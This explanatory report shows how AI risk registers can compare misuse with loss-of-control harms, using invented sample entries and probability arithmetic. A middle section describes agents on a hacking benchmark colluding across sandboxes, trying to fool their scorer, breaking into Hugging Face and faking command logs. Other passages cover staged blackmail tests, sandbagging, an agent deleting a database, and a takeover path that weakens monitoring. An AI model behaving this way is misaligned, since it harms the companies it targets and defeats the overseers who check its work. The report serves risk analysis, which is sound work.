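# Comparing loss-of-control and misuse harms in a single AI risk register

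## What a shared register of AI risks has to compare

A risk register is a maintained list of risks that gives each one's description, likelihood, severity, owner and planned response. AI developers and governments now keep registers for AI, and two kinds of risk in them are hard to compare. Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately using an AI system as a tool, for example to build a pathogen or attack a network. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Work on both draws on the same budget and the same few specialists, so an organisation that lists both must either rank them against each other or justify not doing so.

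### Who keeps a register, and what for

The *Risk Register* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, gives one definition as "a central record of current risks, and related information". The record covers both the risks the organisation has accepted and those it plans to reduce.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller entry for companies that build the most capable AI models. The entry names one person responsible for the risk and gives the level of risk from the company's riskiest model, before and after safeguards. It lists measurements that stand in for the risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and others that show whether the safeguards work. It also states how strong the safeguards must be at each level of the risk measurements, and includes an action plan with dates and resources. Under the framework,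 a company that cannot reach the required level of protection would have to halt development until it can.

Governments keep risk registers mainly to plan for emergencies and to direct effort. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It rates the likelihood and impact of each of its 95 entries, from floods to pandemics, on standard scales so that planners can compare them. Britain's science department has kept a separate list for AI since 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Clark (2024) said the list's purpose is to track AI risks and reduce their impact and likelihood. In a later answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) confirmed that the list includes loss-of-control scenarios alongside risks to national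 security, defence, the economy and society.

A regulator can also supply the headings and leave companies to fill in the entries, which is roughly how the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works. The code names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). It also requires companies to give their reasons for releasing a model (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

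Register entries also guide spending. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages UK departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it, because the pooled logs help officials see where work on causes and safeguards would help most. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on responding to incidents that involve AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies that governments normally prepare for. An emergency planner who can run only one exercise next year still has to choose between rehearsing for that incident and rehearsing for a pandemic.

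### One scenario of each kind

Ziosi and colleagues describe a simple case of misuse. A criminal group of moderate means attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An AI system follows the group's instructions throughout, harvesting email addresses, generating the malicious code and writing convincing messages to deliver it. Each step takes less skill and time than before. Attacks become more frequent, more of them succeed, and the companies lose more money.

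Loss of control could occur when a company gives a group of AI agents the job of keeping its servers running. The agents have passwords and a budget, and their training has rewarded them for uptime. When technicians try to shut them down, the agents work around the shutdown as they would any other fault, by copying themselves to rented machines elsewhere. Nobody ordered the damage, and it can't be ended quickly because switching off one copy leaves the others running.

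Specialists disagree about how bad a situation must be to count as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on reversibility. Under the EU code, loss of control is not necessarily irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment by a large group of experts, defines it as leaving people with no clear path to regaining control. The researchers placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), and distinguished three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great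 expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as with human extinction.

The runaway server agents would belong in the first or second degree, depending on the damage. Takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity, is the extreme form of loss of control. If a register has only a single entry for "loss of control", readers therefore can't tell whether it refers to a week of expensive repairs or human extinction. "Misuse" is similarly broad, since it covers both a ransomware gang and a group that releases an engineered virus.

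### What an entry measures

Likelihood is the chance that an event happens within a stated period, and severity is how bad its consequences would be. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards express the level of risk as a combination of the two, without specifying how to combine them.

A scenario's severity depends on its harm endpoint, which is the outcome an assessor uses to score it, such as deaths, money lost or permanent human disempowerment. One event can have several endpoints. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an entry in which an attacker plants destructive malware in a water company's control systems. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, recovery could take several months, and some people are injured or die. Two assessors will rate the severity of this attack very differently if one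 scores it by deaths and the other by the length of the disruption.

Some registers also need an endpoint for existential outcomes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second half of this definition covers futures in which people survive but never again decide anything important. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which has a much lower threshold of something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

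A common threshold is one way to compare unlike risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged how likely each of 24 areas of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance at 10% or higher for 18 of the 24. The threshold makes the areas comparable, but it shows only whether a harm exceeds it, so a pandemic that kills two million people counts the same as extinction.

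### Why the two kinds resist comparison

Misuse and loss of control differ most obviously in who acts. Misuse involves a person who intends harm, so a company can check its customers' identities and shut down malicious accounts, two of the measures Chin lists against intentional harm. In a loss-of-control event, the AI system itself takes the harmful steps, and there may be no attacker to identify or deter.

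Past cases provide more evidence about some AI risks than others. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) judges that misuse has already caused considerable real harm, while the conditions that could trigger catastrophic and existential risks remain poorly understood. The UK's House of Lords Library considers it uncertain how likely or how damaging loss of control may be. The evidence also varies among misuse risks. Past cyberattacks provide plenty of data, but there is no comparable run of cases for a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help. An assessor must estimate that risk by argument, much as with AI takeover.

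The register also has to compare worst cases. In most scenarios, a cyberattack or even a terrible pandemic would leave survivors who could rebuild and take precautions against the next one. At worst, nobody would recover from a loss of control, so there would be no chance to correct the safeguards afterward.

The number of deaths is a good measure of some of these harms but hardly captures others. Ransomware mostly costs its victims money, and permanent disempowerment could in principle kill no one. Ziosi and colleagues list economic, physical, social and rights-based harms among the risks of advanced AI and observe that they may seem impossible to put on one scale.

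Finally, the two kinds of harm share causes, so the lines of a register shouldn't be treated as separate problems. Skill at breaking into computers makes a model useful to a criminal and also makes a runaway agent harder to stop. A thief who copies a model and removes its safeguards might start agents that the thief can't control either, which would turn misuse into loss of control. Some safeguards also address both kinds of harm. Containment, as Campos and colleagues use the term, includes both information security, which keeps outsiders from stealing a model, and confining a model that acts as an agent. Spending on containment therefore lowers both risks, which is easy to overlook when entries are ranked separately.

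### Four methods and a register to try them on

An organisation can handle the comparison in four main ways. It can calculate expected deaths by multiplying each outcome's probability by its death toll and adding up the results. It can combine separate ratings of deaths, economic loss, damage to institutions and other harms into a single severity number, called a multi-attribute score. It can give existential outcomes lexical priority, so that any difference in existential risk outweighs every difference in anything else. Or it can keep separate tracks, assessing each kind of risk against its own thresholds and never ranking one kind against another.

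The sample register below illustrates what each method does. It has four entries and covers five years. All of its figures are invented.

| Entry | Kind | Chance over five years | Harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI-aided pandemic | Misuse | 2% | 2 million deaths |
| B: AI-aided cyberattack | Misuse | 20% | 500 deaths, $5 billion lost |
| C: escaped AI agents | Loss of control | 10% | 50 deaths, $2 billion lost |
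| D: AI takeover | Loss of control | 0.1% | 8 billion deaths if everyone dies |

The figure of eight billion deaths in the last row, roughly everyone alive, applies only if a takeover kills everyone. A takeover that left survivors permanently powerless would still be an existential outcome, but its death toll could be anywhere from zero to enormous.

Each kind of risk has one modest entry and one extreme entry, because published lists often mix the kind of risk with its scale. The World Internet Conference, for example, puts misuse and crime in one category and catastrophic and existential risks in another, which includes loss of control over highly autonomous systems. Comparing these categories largely means comparing crime with catastrophe, so a difference in scale looks like a difference between misuse and loss of control. But misuse can also be catastrophic, as with an engineered pandemic,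 and a few escaped agents may do less damage than an ordinary criminal gang.

Including a large and a small entry on each side makes it possible to distinguish the effect of scale from the effect of loss of control. A method that puts A and D above B and C ranks by scale, while one that puts C and D above A and B gives extra weight to loss of control itself, and its users should be able to explain why. Comparing B and C also provides a check on the method. The cyberattack (B) is more likely than the agents' escape (C), kills more people and costs more, so on these figures alone no sensible ranking puts C above B. Anyone who ranks C higher must be relying on information outside the table, perhaps a belief that escaped agents make a takeover more likely.

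### When the method decides the order

A risk register distorts priorities when its scoring method, rather than the evidence, determines which risks get attention. The clearest sign is rank reversal, where the scoring method changes the order of two risks without any new evidence.

This happens easily in the sample register, even before anyone applies one of the four methods. Sorting by likelihood gives the order B, C, A, D, with takeover at the bottom, while sorting by deaths gives D, A, B, C, with takeover at the top, even though the facts in the table are the same. By contrast, if investigators discovered that agents had already escaped from several companies, and the owner of entry C raised its likelihood from 10% to 30%, C would rightly pass B on likelihood because the evidence had changed.

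A rule that looks purely administrative can give equally likely risks different likelihood scores. In the British national register, officials assess malicious risks such as cyberattacks over two years and other risks over five. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the sound reason that malicious threats can change much more quickly. Suppose an attack and an accident each have a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The attack has a chance of about 4% over two years, which earns a likelihood score of 3 out of 5, while the accident has a chance of nearly 10% over five years, which earns a 4. If a register of AI risks applied the same rule, with misuse counted as malicious and loss of control as accidental, a loss-of-control event with a 2% annual chance would get a higher likelihood score than a misuse event with the same annual chance.

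Some influence of this kind is unavoidable, since any ranking needs a rule for weighing a likely small harm against an unlikely enormous one. Numerical scores can hide how much the ranking depends on that rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different fields or allocate resources.

Lopsided priorities are not always a distortion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies' published safety policies and found that measures against loss of control were the weakest part of their plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%. The reviewers acknowledge that this may reflect reasonable uncertainty about what works. If so, the companies are responding to the evidence, though it is thin. But if they do little because their forms have no place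 for a harm without precedent, the low priority is a product of the method, not the companies' judgment. The 6% score is consistent with both explanations.

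## Writing the entries and estimating how likely they are

The sample register gives an AI-aided pandemic a 2% chance, but "AI-aided" could cover only pandemics that nobody could have started without AI, or every pandemic started by someone who had consulted a chatbot. Whoever writes an entry should therefore specify six things before estimating anything: the actor, the pathway, the harm endpoint, the time window, the baseline without AI, and the safeguards in place.

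### Six points to settle first

The actor comes first because it determines which safeguards are relevant. Chin distinguishes risks that come from people, from AI systems and from the two in combination, and an entry called "AI causes a pandemic" could mean any of these. If whoever wrote it had terrorists in mind, the budget may go on checking customers' identities, which would not stop an AI system acting without anyone's instructions. Sometimes there is no obvious actor. The House of Lords Library describes a passive form of loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI decisions because the decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, or because competition pushes them to automate. Such an entry should name the people who hand over the decisions, because they could stop doing so.

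The pathway is the chain of events leading from the AI system to the harm. Chin divides it into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological misuse, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Writers often leave the chain vague. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on where AI might lead and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its cost.

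An entry can also be too detailed. A scenario that specifies the company, the virus and the month has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, even if the general danger is great. Ziosi and colleagues note that a single AI risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios, none of them dominant. It makes sense to write one entry for the family and split it only where the scenarios differ greatly in scale or need different plans. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that the British national register works this way, with separate entries for coastal, river and surface-water floods under one number (51a, 51b and 51c).

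The likelihood in an entry has to be the likelihood of its harm endpoint. An assessor who multiplies entry D's 0.1% chance of takeover by its 8 billion deaths has assumed that every takeover kills everyone. British officials avoid this mismatch by first describing the worst plausible version of an event, leaving out highly unlikely variations, and then judging how likely that scenario is. Under that rule, a register of AI risks might include the escaped agents but omit takeover, so an organisation that worries about takeover needs to give it a separate entry.

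An entry also needs a start date and a length of time, because "a 10% chance of escaped agents" can't be interpreted without them. Stix and colleagues point out that loss of control can happen gradually and unnoticed, with no clear moment when it occurred. The person writing the entry can work around this by dating the event from something observable, such as the first failed attempt to shut a system down.

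The baseline is what would happen without AI. Suppose analysts put the five-year chance of a deliberately caused pandemic at 1.5% without AI and 2.5% with it. AI adds one percentage point, so a register of AI risks that lists the full 2.5% exaggerates AI's part. For escaped AI agents the baseline is zero, since they can't exist without AI. Comparing total misuse risk with total loss-of-control risk therefore overstates the relative importance of misuse. A developer also has to choose whether to include competitors' models in the baseline, because an attacker who can't use its model may turn to one of theirs. The developer's model may add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI, but hardly any compared with a world where every other model is still available. Either figure can be useful, but they belong in separate columns.

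Finally, the author has to state which safeguards the estimate assumes. If one team scores misuse with safeguards in place and another scores loss of control without them, the scores can't be meaningfully compared. The EU code of practice calls for a safety margin in case people bypass or disable the safeguards, or a model improves after testing, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often leave it out.

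Two entries from the sample register might look like this once the six points are settled. The details, like the figures, are invented.

| Point | A: AI-aided pandemic | C: escaped AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A small group with some laboratory training | Agents that run a company's servers; no person intends harm |
| Pathway | A model helps the group make and release a virus | Agents copy themselves elsewhere to avoid shutdown and disrupt hospitals and payments |
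| Harm endpoint | 2 million deaths | 50 deaths, $2 billion lost |
| Time window | Five years from today | Five years from today |
| Baseline | Excludes pandemics that would have happened anyway | None |
| Safeguards | Today's, with a margin for failure | Today's, with a margin for failure |

### When one event fits two entries

Suppose a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose behaviour conflicts with what people want, releases a pathogen. A biosecurity team would call this a biological risk because the response involves vaccines and quarantine, while a team that studies AI behaviour would call it loss of control. Risks can also overlap through an earlier cause, such as AI systems speeding up AI research. This could soon produce a model that is more useful to terrorists, and also one whose work people can no longer check. Both teams can correctly raise their estimates for this reason, but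 the same cause then affects two rows of the register.

Counting the same event in two entries overstates the total risk. Suppose that over five years, people have a 2% chance of causing a pandemic with AI's help, and a misaligned system has a 0.5% chance of causing one by itself. The biosecurity team covers pandemics of either origin and writes 2.5%. The AI team covers everything a misaligned system might do, so its entry includes the same 0.5%. Adding up the pandemic risk across the register then gives 3%, a fifth too high. A safeguard against pandemics started by AI systems also looks twice as valuable as it is. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts covering 24 areas of risk. Those areas overlap, so their chances of catastrophe should not be added together either.

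One remedy is to classify an event as misuse if a person intends the harm and as loss of control if nobody does. Most events then fit only one category, and the categories roughly match the safeguards. The rule works less well when someone deliberately builds a system that is hard to control. The House of Lords Library counts this as loss of control and suggests that people might do it to harm others or to protect the system from interference. If a saboteur releases an agent designed to resist shutdown, the event is both misuse and loss of control.

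Sorting scenarios by final outcome avoids having to determine motives. Stix and colleagues sorted their 12 concrete scenarios this way because most involved several mechanisms, often with one setting off another, and they couldn't consistently separate them. Four scenarios ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. War, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people accounted for one each. This sorting suits an emergency planner, because hospitals need the same number of beds whoever released the virus. It is nearly useless for comparing misuse with loss of control, since both can appear under the same heading. The categories can also overlap. As the researchers acknowledge, something has to cause extinction, so a pandemic that kills everyone could go under either heading.

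A causal diagram can show both kinds of information. Each cause, event and outcome gets one box, and arrows run from causes to effects, so automated AI research appears once, with arrows to several events. Ziosi and colleagues note that nuclear engineers have long used related tools. Fault trees trace an accident back to its causes, and event trees follow an initial failure forward to its possible results.

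The diagram helps assessors estimate how likely two events are to happen together. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a powerful model within five years. If they do, there is a 20% chance that they use it for a major cyberattack and an independent 20% chance that they start agents that escape their control. The register therefore lists each event at 2%. An assessor who treats the two rows as unrelated will put the chance of both happening at 0.04%. The true figure is 0.4%, ten times as high, because a single theft can lead to both.

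However, diagrams take a lot of work because somebody has to supply a probability for every arrow, often without data. A board of directors also can't easily rank boxes and arrows. A reasonable compromise is to do the calculations on the diagram and then produce a register from it. The register would list each event under one category according to intent and tag it with its outcome. The system that releases a pathogen would go under loss of control with a biological tag, and the biosecurity team would plan for it but not score it again.

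### Two years against five

The British practice of judging malicious risks over two years and other risks over five would put misuse and loss of control over different periods. If the chance of the event is the same every year and one year doesn't affect the next, a probability p over T years becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T) over t years. Here 1 − p is the chance that the event doesn't happen in T years, and the exponent converts it to the chance for t years.

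In the sample register's invented figures, the cyberattack in entry B has a 20% chance over five years, which converts to about 8.5% over two. If the register listed B's two-year figure beside the five-year figure of 10% for the escaped agents in entry C, C would look more likely than B only because the periods differ. Over any common period, B is about twice as likely.

Scaling a probability in proportion to time is close enough for small probabilities (it gives 8% here) but not for large ones. An 80% chance over five years comes to 47% over two years, whereas proportional scaling gives 32%.

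A constant yearly chance is a doubtful assumption for AI, whose abilities change quickly. If the yearly chance of the attack rises from 1% to 2%, 4%, 6% and then 9%, the five-year total is still about 20%, but the chance in the first two years is only 3%. An organisation that expects risk to rise should estimate each year separately, or at least use the same time window for every entry.

The British definition of likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the window. This works well for pandemics but doesn't show how often an event is expected to recur. The highest likelihood score covers anything above 25%, so an attack that officials expect once in the window gets the same score as one they expect ten times. For frequent kinds of misuse, the expected number of events is more informative.

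### Recording how hard an event is to stop

A count of deaths or dollars measures damage after it is done, but planners also need to know whether anyone could interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues try to capture this with persistence, the second axis of their grading of loss of control. Persistence covers how hard it is to keep the AI system from taking further harmful actions and to interrupt the harm already under way. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

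Entry C shows why persistence matters. Its 50 deaths and $2 billion could come from agents that engineers delete after one afternoon, or from agents that are still running six months later. In the second case, the agents may do more damage, and the response calls for agreements with the companies that rent out computers. A misuse entry could record persistence too, since a pathogen keeps spreading after the police arrest whoever released it.

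The researchers set the lower limit for "bounded" loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses, based on a 2011 US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data. Entry C falls just above that limit. Entry D counts as "strict" loss of control if everyone dies. A takeover that left people alive but powerless has no clear place in the grading, because the researchers excluded disempowerment as too uncertain.

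In practice, the researchers used a single estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, reasoning that an event which is harder to interrupt lasts longer and so costs more. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, which makes it impossible to distinguish a huge power failure that engineers repair in a day from a minor nuisance that nobody can delete. A register should rate persistence directly, perhaps by the time needed to stop the system and the time needed to stop the damage.

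### Evidence about misuse

British officials judge how likely an attack is by weighing attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Assessors of AI misuse have some evidence about each, mainly from incident records, uplift studies and capability tests.

Incident records show only part of what attackers have done. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD rely on voluntary reports and don't share a common format, so their cases aren't a representative sample. Ransomware victims may also not know whether the attackers used AI.

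Uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's ability to cause harm, typically by comparing people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools. They provide the most direct evidence about the baseline. But realistic studies need many qualified participants, and in sensitive fields they carry security risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often study such uplift too little, even in cyber offence.

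Capability tests are cheaper and far more common. They show what a model can do, which is only one part of risk. They may also understate its abilities if testers allow it less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a task can change the score too. To turn a score into a likelihood, an assessor still has to estimate how many people want to carry out a given attack and what currently stops them. Researchers have begun to build numerical models of cyberattacks that do this.

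### Evidence about loss of control

Loss of control has no comparable history of cases, so assessors look to smaller failures, experiments and expert opinion. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's database after being told not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both would count as "deviation", the mildest grade on their scale, but Stix and colleagues suggest that some failures like these could be early warnings of worse ones.

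Behavioural tests put models in staged situations. The House of Lords Library cites one in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information inside a simulated company. This shows that the behaviour can occur under pressure, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. A reassuring result is also hard to interpret, because a model might deliberately underperform to hide its capabilities. The Library's briefing for a January 2026 debate reported that experts agreed AI systems were not yet capable of undermining human control.

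That July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators were two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

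OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. Between 30% and 40% of the tasks are impossible by the permitted route. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some that were looking for ways to cheat found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

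Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. In their recorded reasoning, they described the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but they joined it anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, though all the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

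This is strong evidence for entry C. Without instructions from anyone, agents found each other, divided up the work, risked failing their own tasks to help the group and broke into a real company. An assessor should now rate escaped agents as more likely. The incident also shows how much the assumed safeguards matter. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A small share of the agents ran on a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test. An entry limited to released products with their safeguards on would not have covered either model.

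The evidence about takeover is much weaker. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the investigators saw them try to fool the scorer, not people. Activity on Hugging Face declined once many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had produced little of use, but the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued beyond the period studied. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the transcripts, and they found errors in its work.

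Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, nevertheless finds the incident alarming. In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Cotra reasons that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring. As the company delegated more of its work, they might gain control of its research, and eventually of the systems that governments and armies depend on. Cotra expects agents to be able to set up such an operation within about six months.

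"More than 50% of the way" describes a distance rather than a probability, so it doesn't belong in a likelihood column. The remaining distance may be the hardest part. A commenter on the essay suggests a simpler interpretation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. This may well have been the motive, but it is only partly reassuring, because agents that will break into a company to pass a test can do serious damage without wanting power.

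Splitting entry D into steps helps show how much the incident should change its estimate. Suppose an assessor had arrived at the invented 0.1% by multiplying three chances: 50% that agents cooperate against instructions on a large scale, 2% that they then keep a foothold people can't remove, and 10% that the foothold leads to takeover. The July incident showed that agents do cooperate in this way, so the first chance rises to 100% and the total doubles to 0.2%. Any larger increase has to come from the other two steps. The faked records are some evidence about the foothold, but the incident provides almost no evidence about whether agents could hold power against people determined to stop them.

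### What forecasters expect

The estimate for takeover therefore relies largely on forecasts. The best-known forecasting exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) made and revised their forecasts over four stages of deliberation.

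*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives estimates of the risk from all causes, including nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The two groups differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe and six on extinction, which is further from anything people have experienced.

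If the yearly risk is constant, those extinction forecasts come to roughly 0.4% and 0.06% over five years. The invented 0.1% in entry D lies between them, but this is a weak check because the forecasts include causes other than AI and predate ChatGPT.

A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, found superforecasters slightly more pessimistic than experts. In May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. So a general disbelief in AI harm can't explain the superforecasters' low figures in 2022. But the new question doesn't help rank the entries in the sample register, because all four would meet its threshold, from the 50 deaths in entry C to the 8 billion in entry D.

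Forecasters' records on AI give some indication of whose estimates to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a top-ranked open mathematical problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have done so in September 2026.

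Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close to the actual result on most tests. The exception was a set of hacking tasks, on which forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. This error matters for the risk register because hacking skill bears on both entry B and entry C.

Todd scored forecasts of abilities and revenue, not of disasters, so the results don't directly show that superforecasters are too optimistic about catastrophe. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. A low estimate of takeover should go up if it assumed slow progress, but may need no change if it assumed people would notice trouble and intervene. An entry should therefore give the reason for its estimate along with a range. The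 Cabinet Office requires something similar in the national register, where each score has a confidence rating based partly on the quality of the evidence, and lines on the chart show the uncertainty. Those lines could be fairly short for the cyberattack in entry B, which has years of records behind it, but would have to be very long for takeover.

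## Converting every risk to expected deaths

Once an entry has a likelihood and a death toll, an assessor can multiply them to get its expected deaths, the average toll if the same five years could happen many times over. The sample register's invented figures then produce this order:

| Entry | Chance over five years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: AI takeover | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |
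| A: AI-aided pandemic | 2% | 2 million | 40,000 |
| B: AI-aided cyberattack | 20% | 500 | 100 |
| C: escaped AI agents | 10% | 50 | 5 |

Expected deaths from takeover are 200 times those from the pandemic. The two loss-of-control entries, D and C, are at opposite ends of the list, so the method ranks by scale and gives no extra weight to loss of control itself. The 8 million expected deaths from takeover are an average, not a possible death toll, because the takeover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and otherwise doesn't happen.

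If takeover kills all 8 billion people, it ranks above A, the pandemic with 40,000 expected deaths, whenever its five-year chance exceeds 5 in a million (40,000 divided by 8 billion). The register's 0.1% could be 100 times too high without changing the order. Two assessors who put the chance at 1% and 0.01% can therefore agree on the ranking, although philosophers dispute whether such small probabilities should govern decisions at all.

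A high total doesn't by itself mean that an entry should get the most money. Suppose spending $10 million would cut the chance of the pandemic from 2% to 1.8%, preventing 4,000 expected deaths. Spending the same amount on takeover would prevent as many if it lowered the chance from 0.1% to 0.09995%. Nobody could measure a change that small, so the choice depends on whether the proposed work is likely to help at all.

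### When the probability is itself uncertain

An honest range for the probability of takeover is very wide. Suppose an assessor can say only that the five-year chance lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, and gives equal weight to each tenfold step in between (a log-uniform distribution). The median is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. The mean is the difference between the two ends divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio, or about 0.11%. The median gives 800,000 expected deaths and the mean about 8.7 million.

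The mean is the right figure for this purpose. If an assessor trusts two experts equally, and one puts the chance of an event at 1% while the other puts it at zero, the assessor should treat the chance as 0.5%. In the takeover example, the highest tenth of the distribution accounts for about 60% of the mean. Raising the upper end from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would multiply the mean by eight, while lowering the bottom end from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would cut it by less than half. An assessor should therefore spend most of their time on the most pessimistic figure that still seems credible.

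The choice between the median and the mean can reverse the ranking. If the range runs from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100, the median is about 3 in a million, just below the break-even point, and the pandemic comes first. The mean is about 0.06%, which puts takeover first by a factor of more than 100. A register should therefore state whether its likelihood column contains medians or means. Surveys usually publish the median forecaster's answer, and an assessor who multiplies it by a death toll will often get a lower result than if they had used the average of the same forecasts.

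### From attempts to harm

For misuse, an assessor can build up the expected harm from three quantities:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

The part due to AI is this product with AI available, minus the same product without it. Entry A could arise from the following figures, which are again invented. Without AI, one group a year tries to start a pandemic, with a 0.2% chance of success. With AI, two groups a year try, each with a 0.3% chance. At 2 million deaths per success, the expected toll rises from 4,000 a year to 12,000, so AI adds 8,000 deaths a year, or 40,000 over five years. More attempts alone would have added 4,000 a year and better odds alone 2,000, but the combined increase is larger than the sum of these because the number of attempts is multiplied by the chance of success.

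The case for using this approach on the most capable AI systems goes back to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. AI companies had instead been setting capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger specified safeguards. A company that sets these separately for each ability may unintentionally tolerate far more risk from one than from another. If it measures cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as deaths, it can divide its safety effort between them consistently. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that this benefit requires only the estimates, which a register can supply without any threshold. A threshold adds the advantage that a company decides, before it has a finished product to defend, how much risk it will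 tolerate.

The researchers mainly object to relying on such thresholds because AI risk estimates are still poor. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate the risk at each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily skew the total. For now, the researchers want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, chiefly by helping companies choose capability thresholds.

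They also want assessors to state any increase over the baseline as an absolute number, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is many more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

### A six-step procedure

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turned the formula into a procedure that analysts can follow:

1. They choose scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. The researchers' own lists for cyberattacks yield 560 combinations, so analysts keep only those that past cases, or the particular strengths of AI, make most important.
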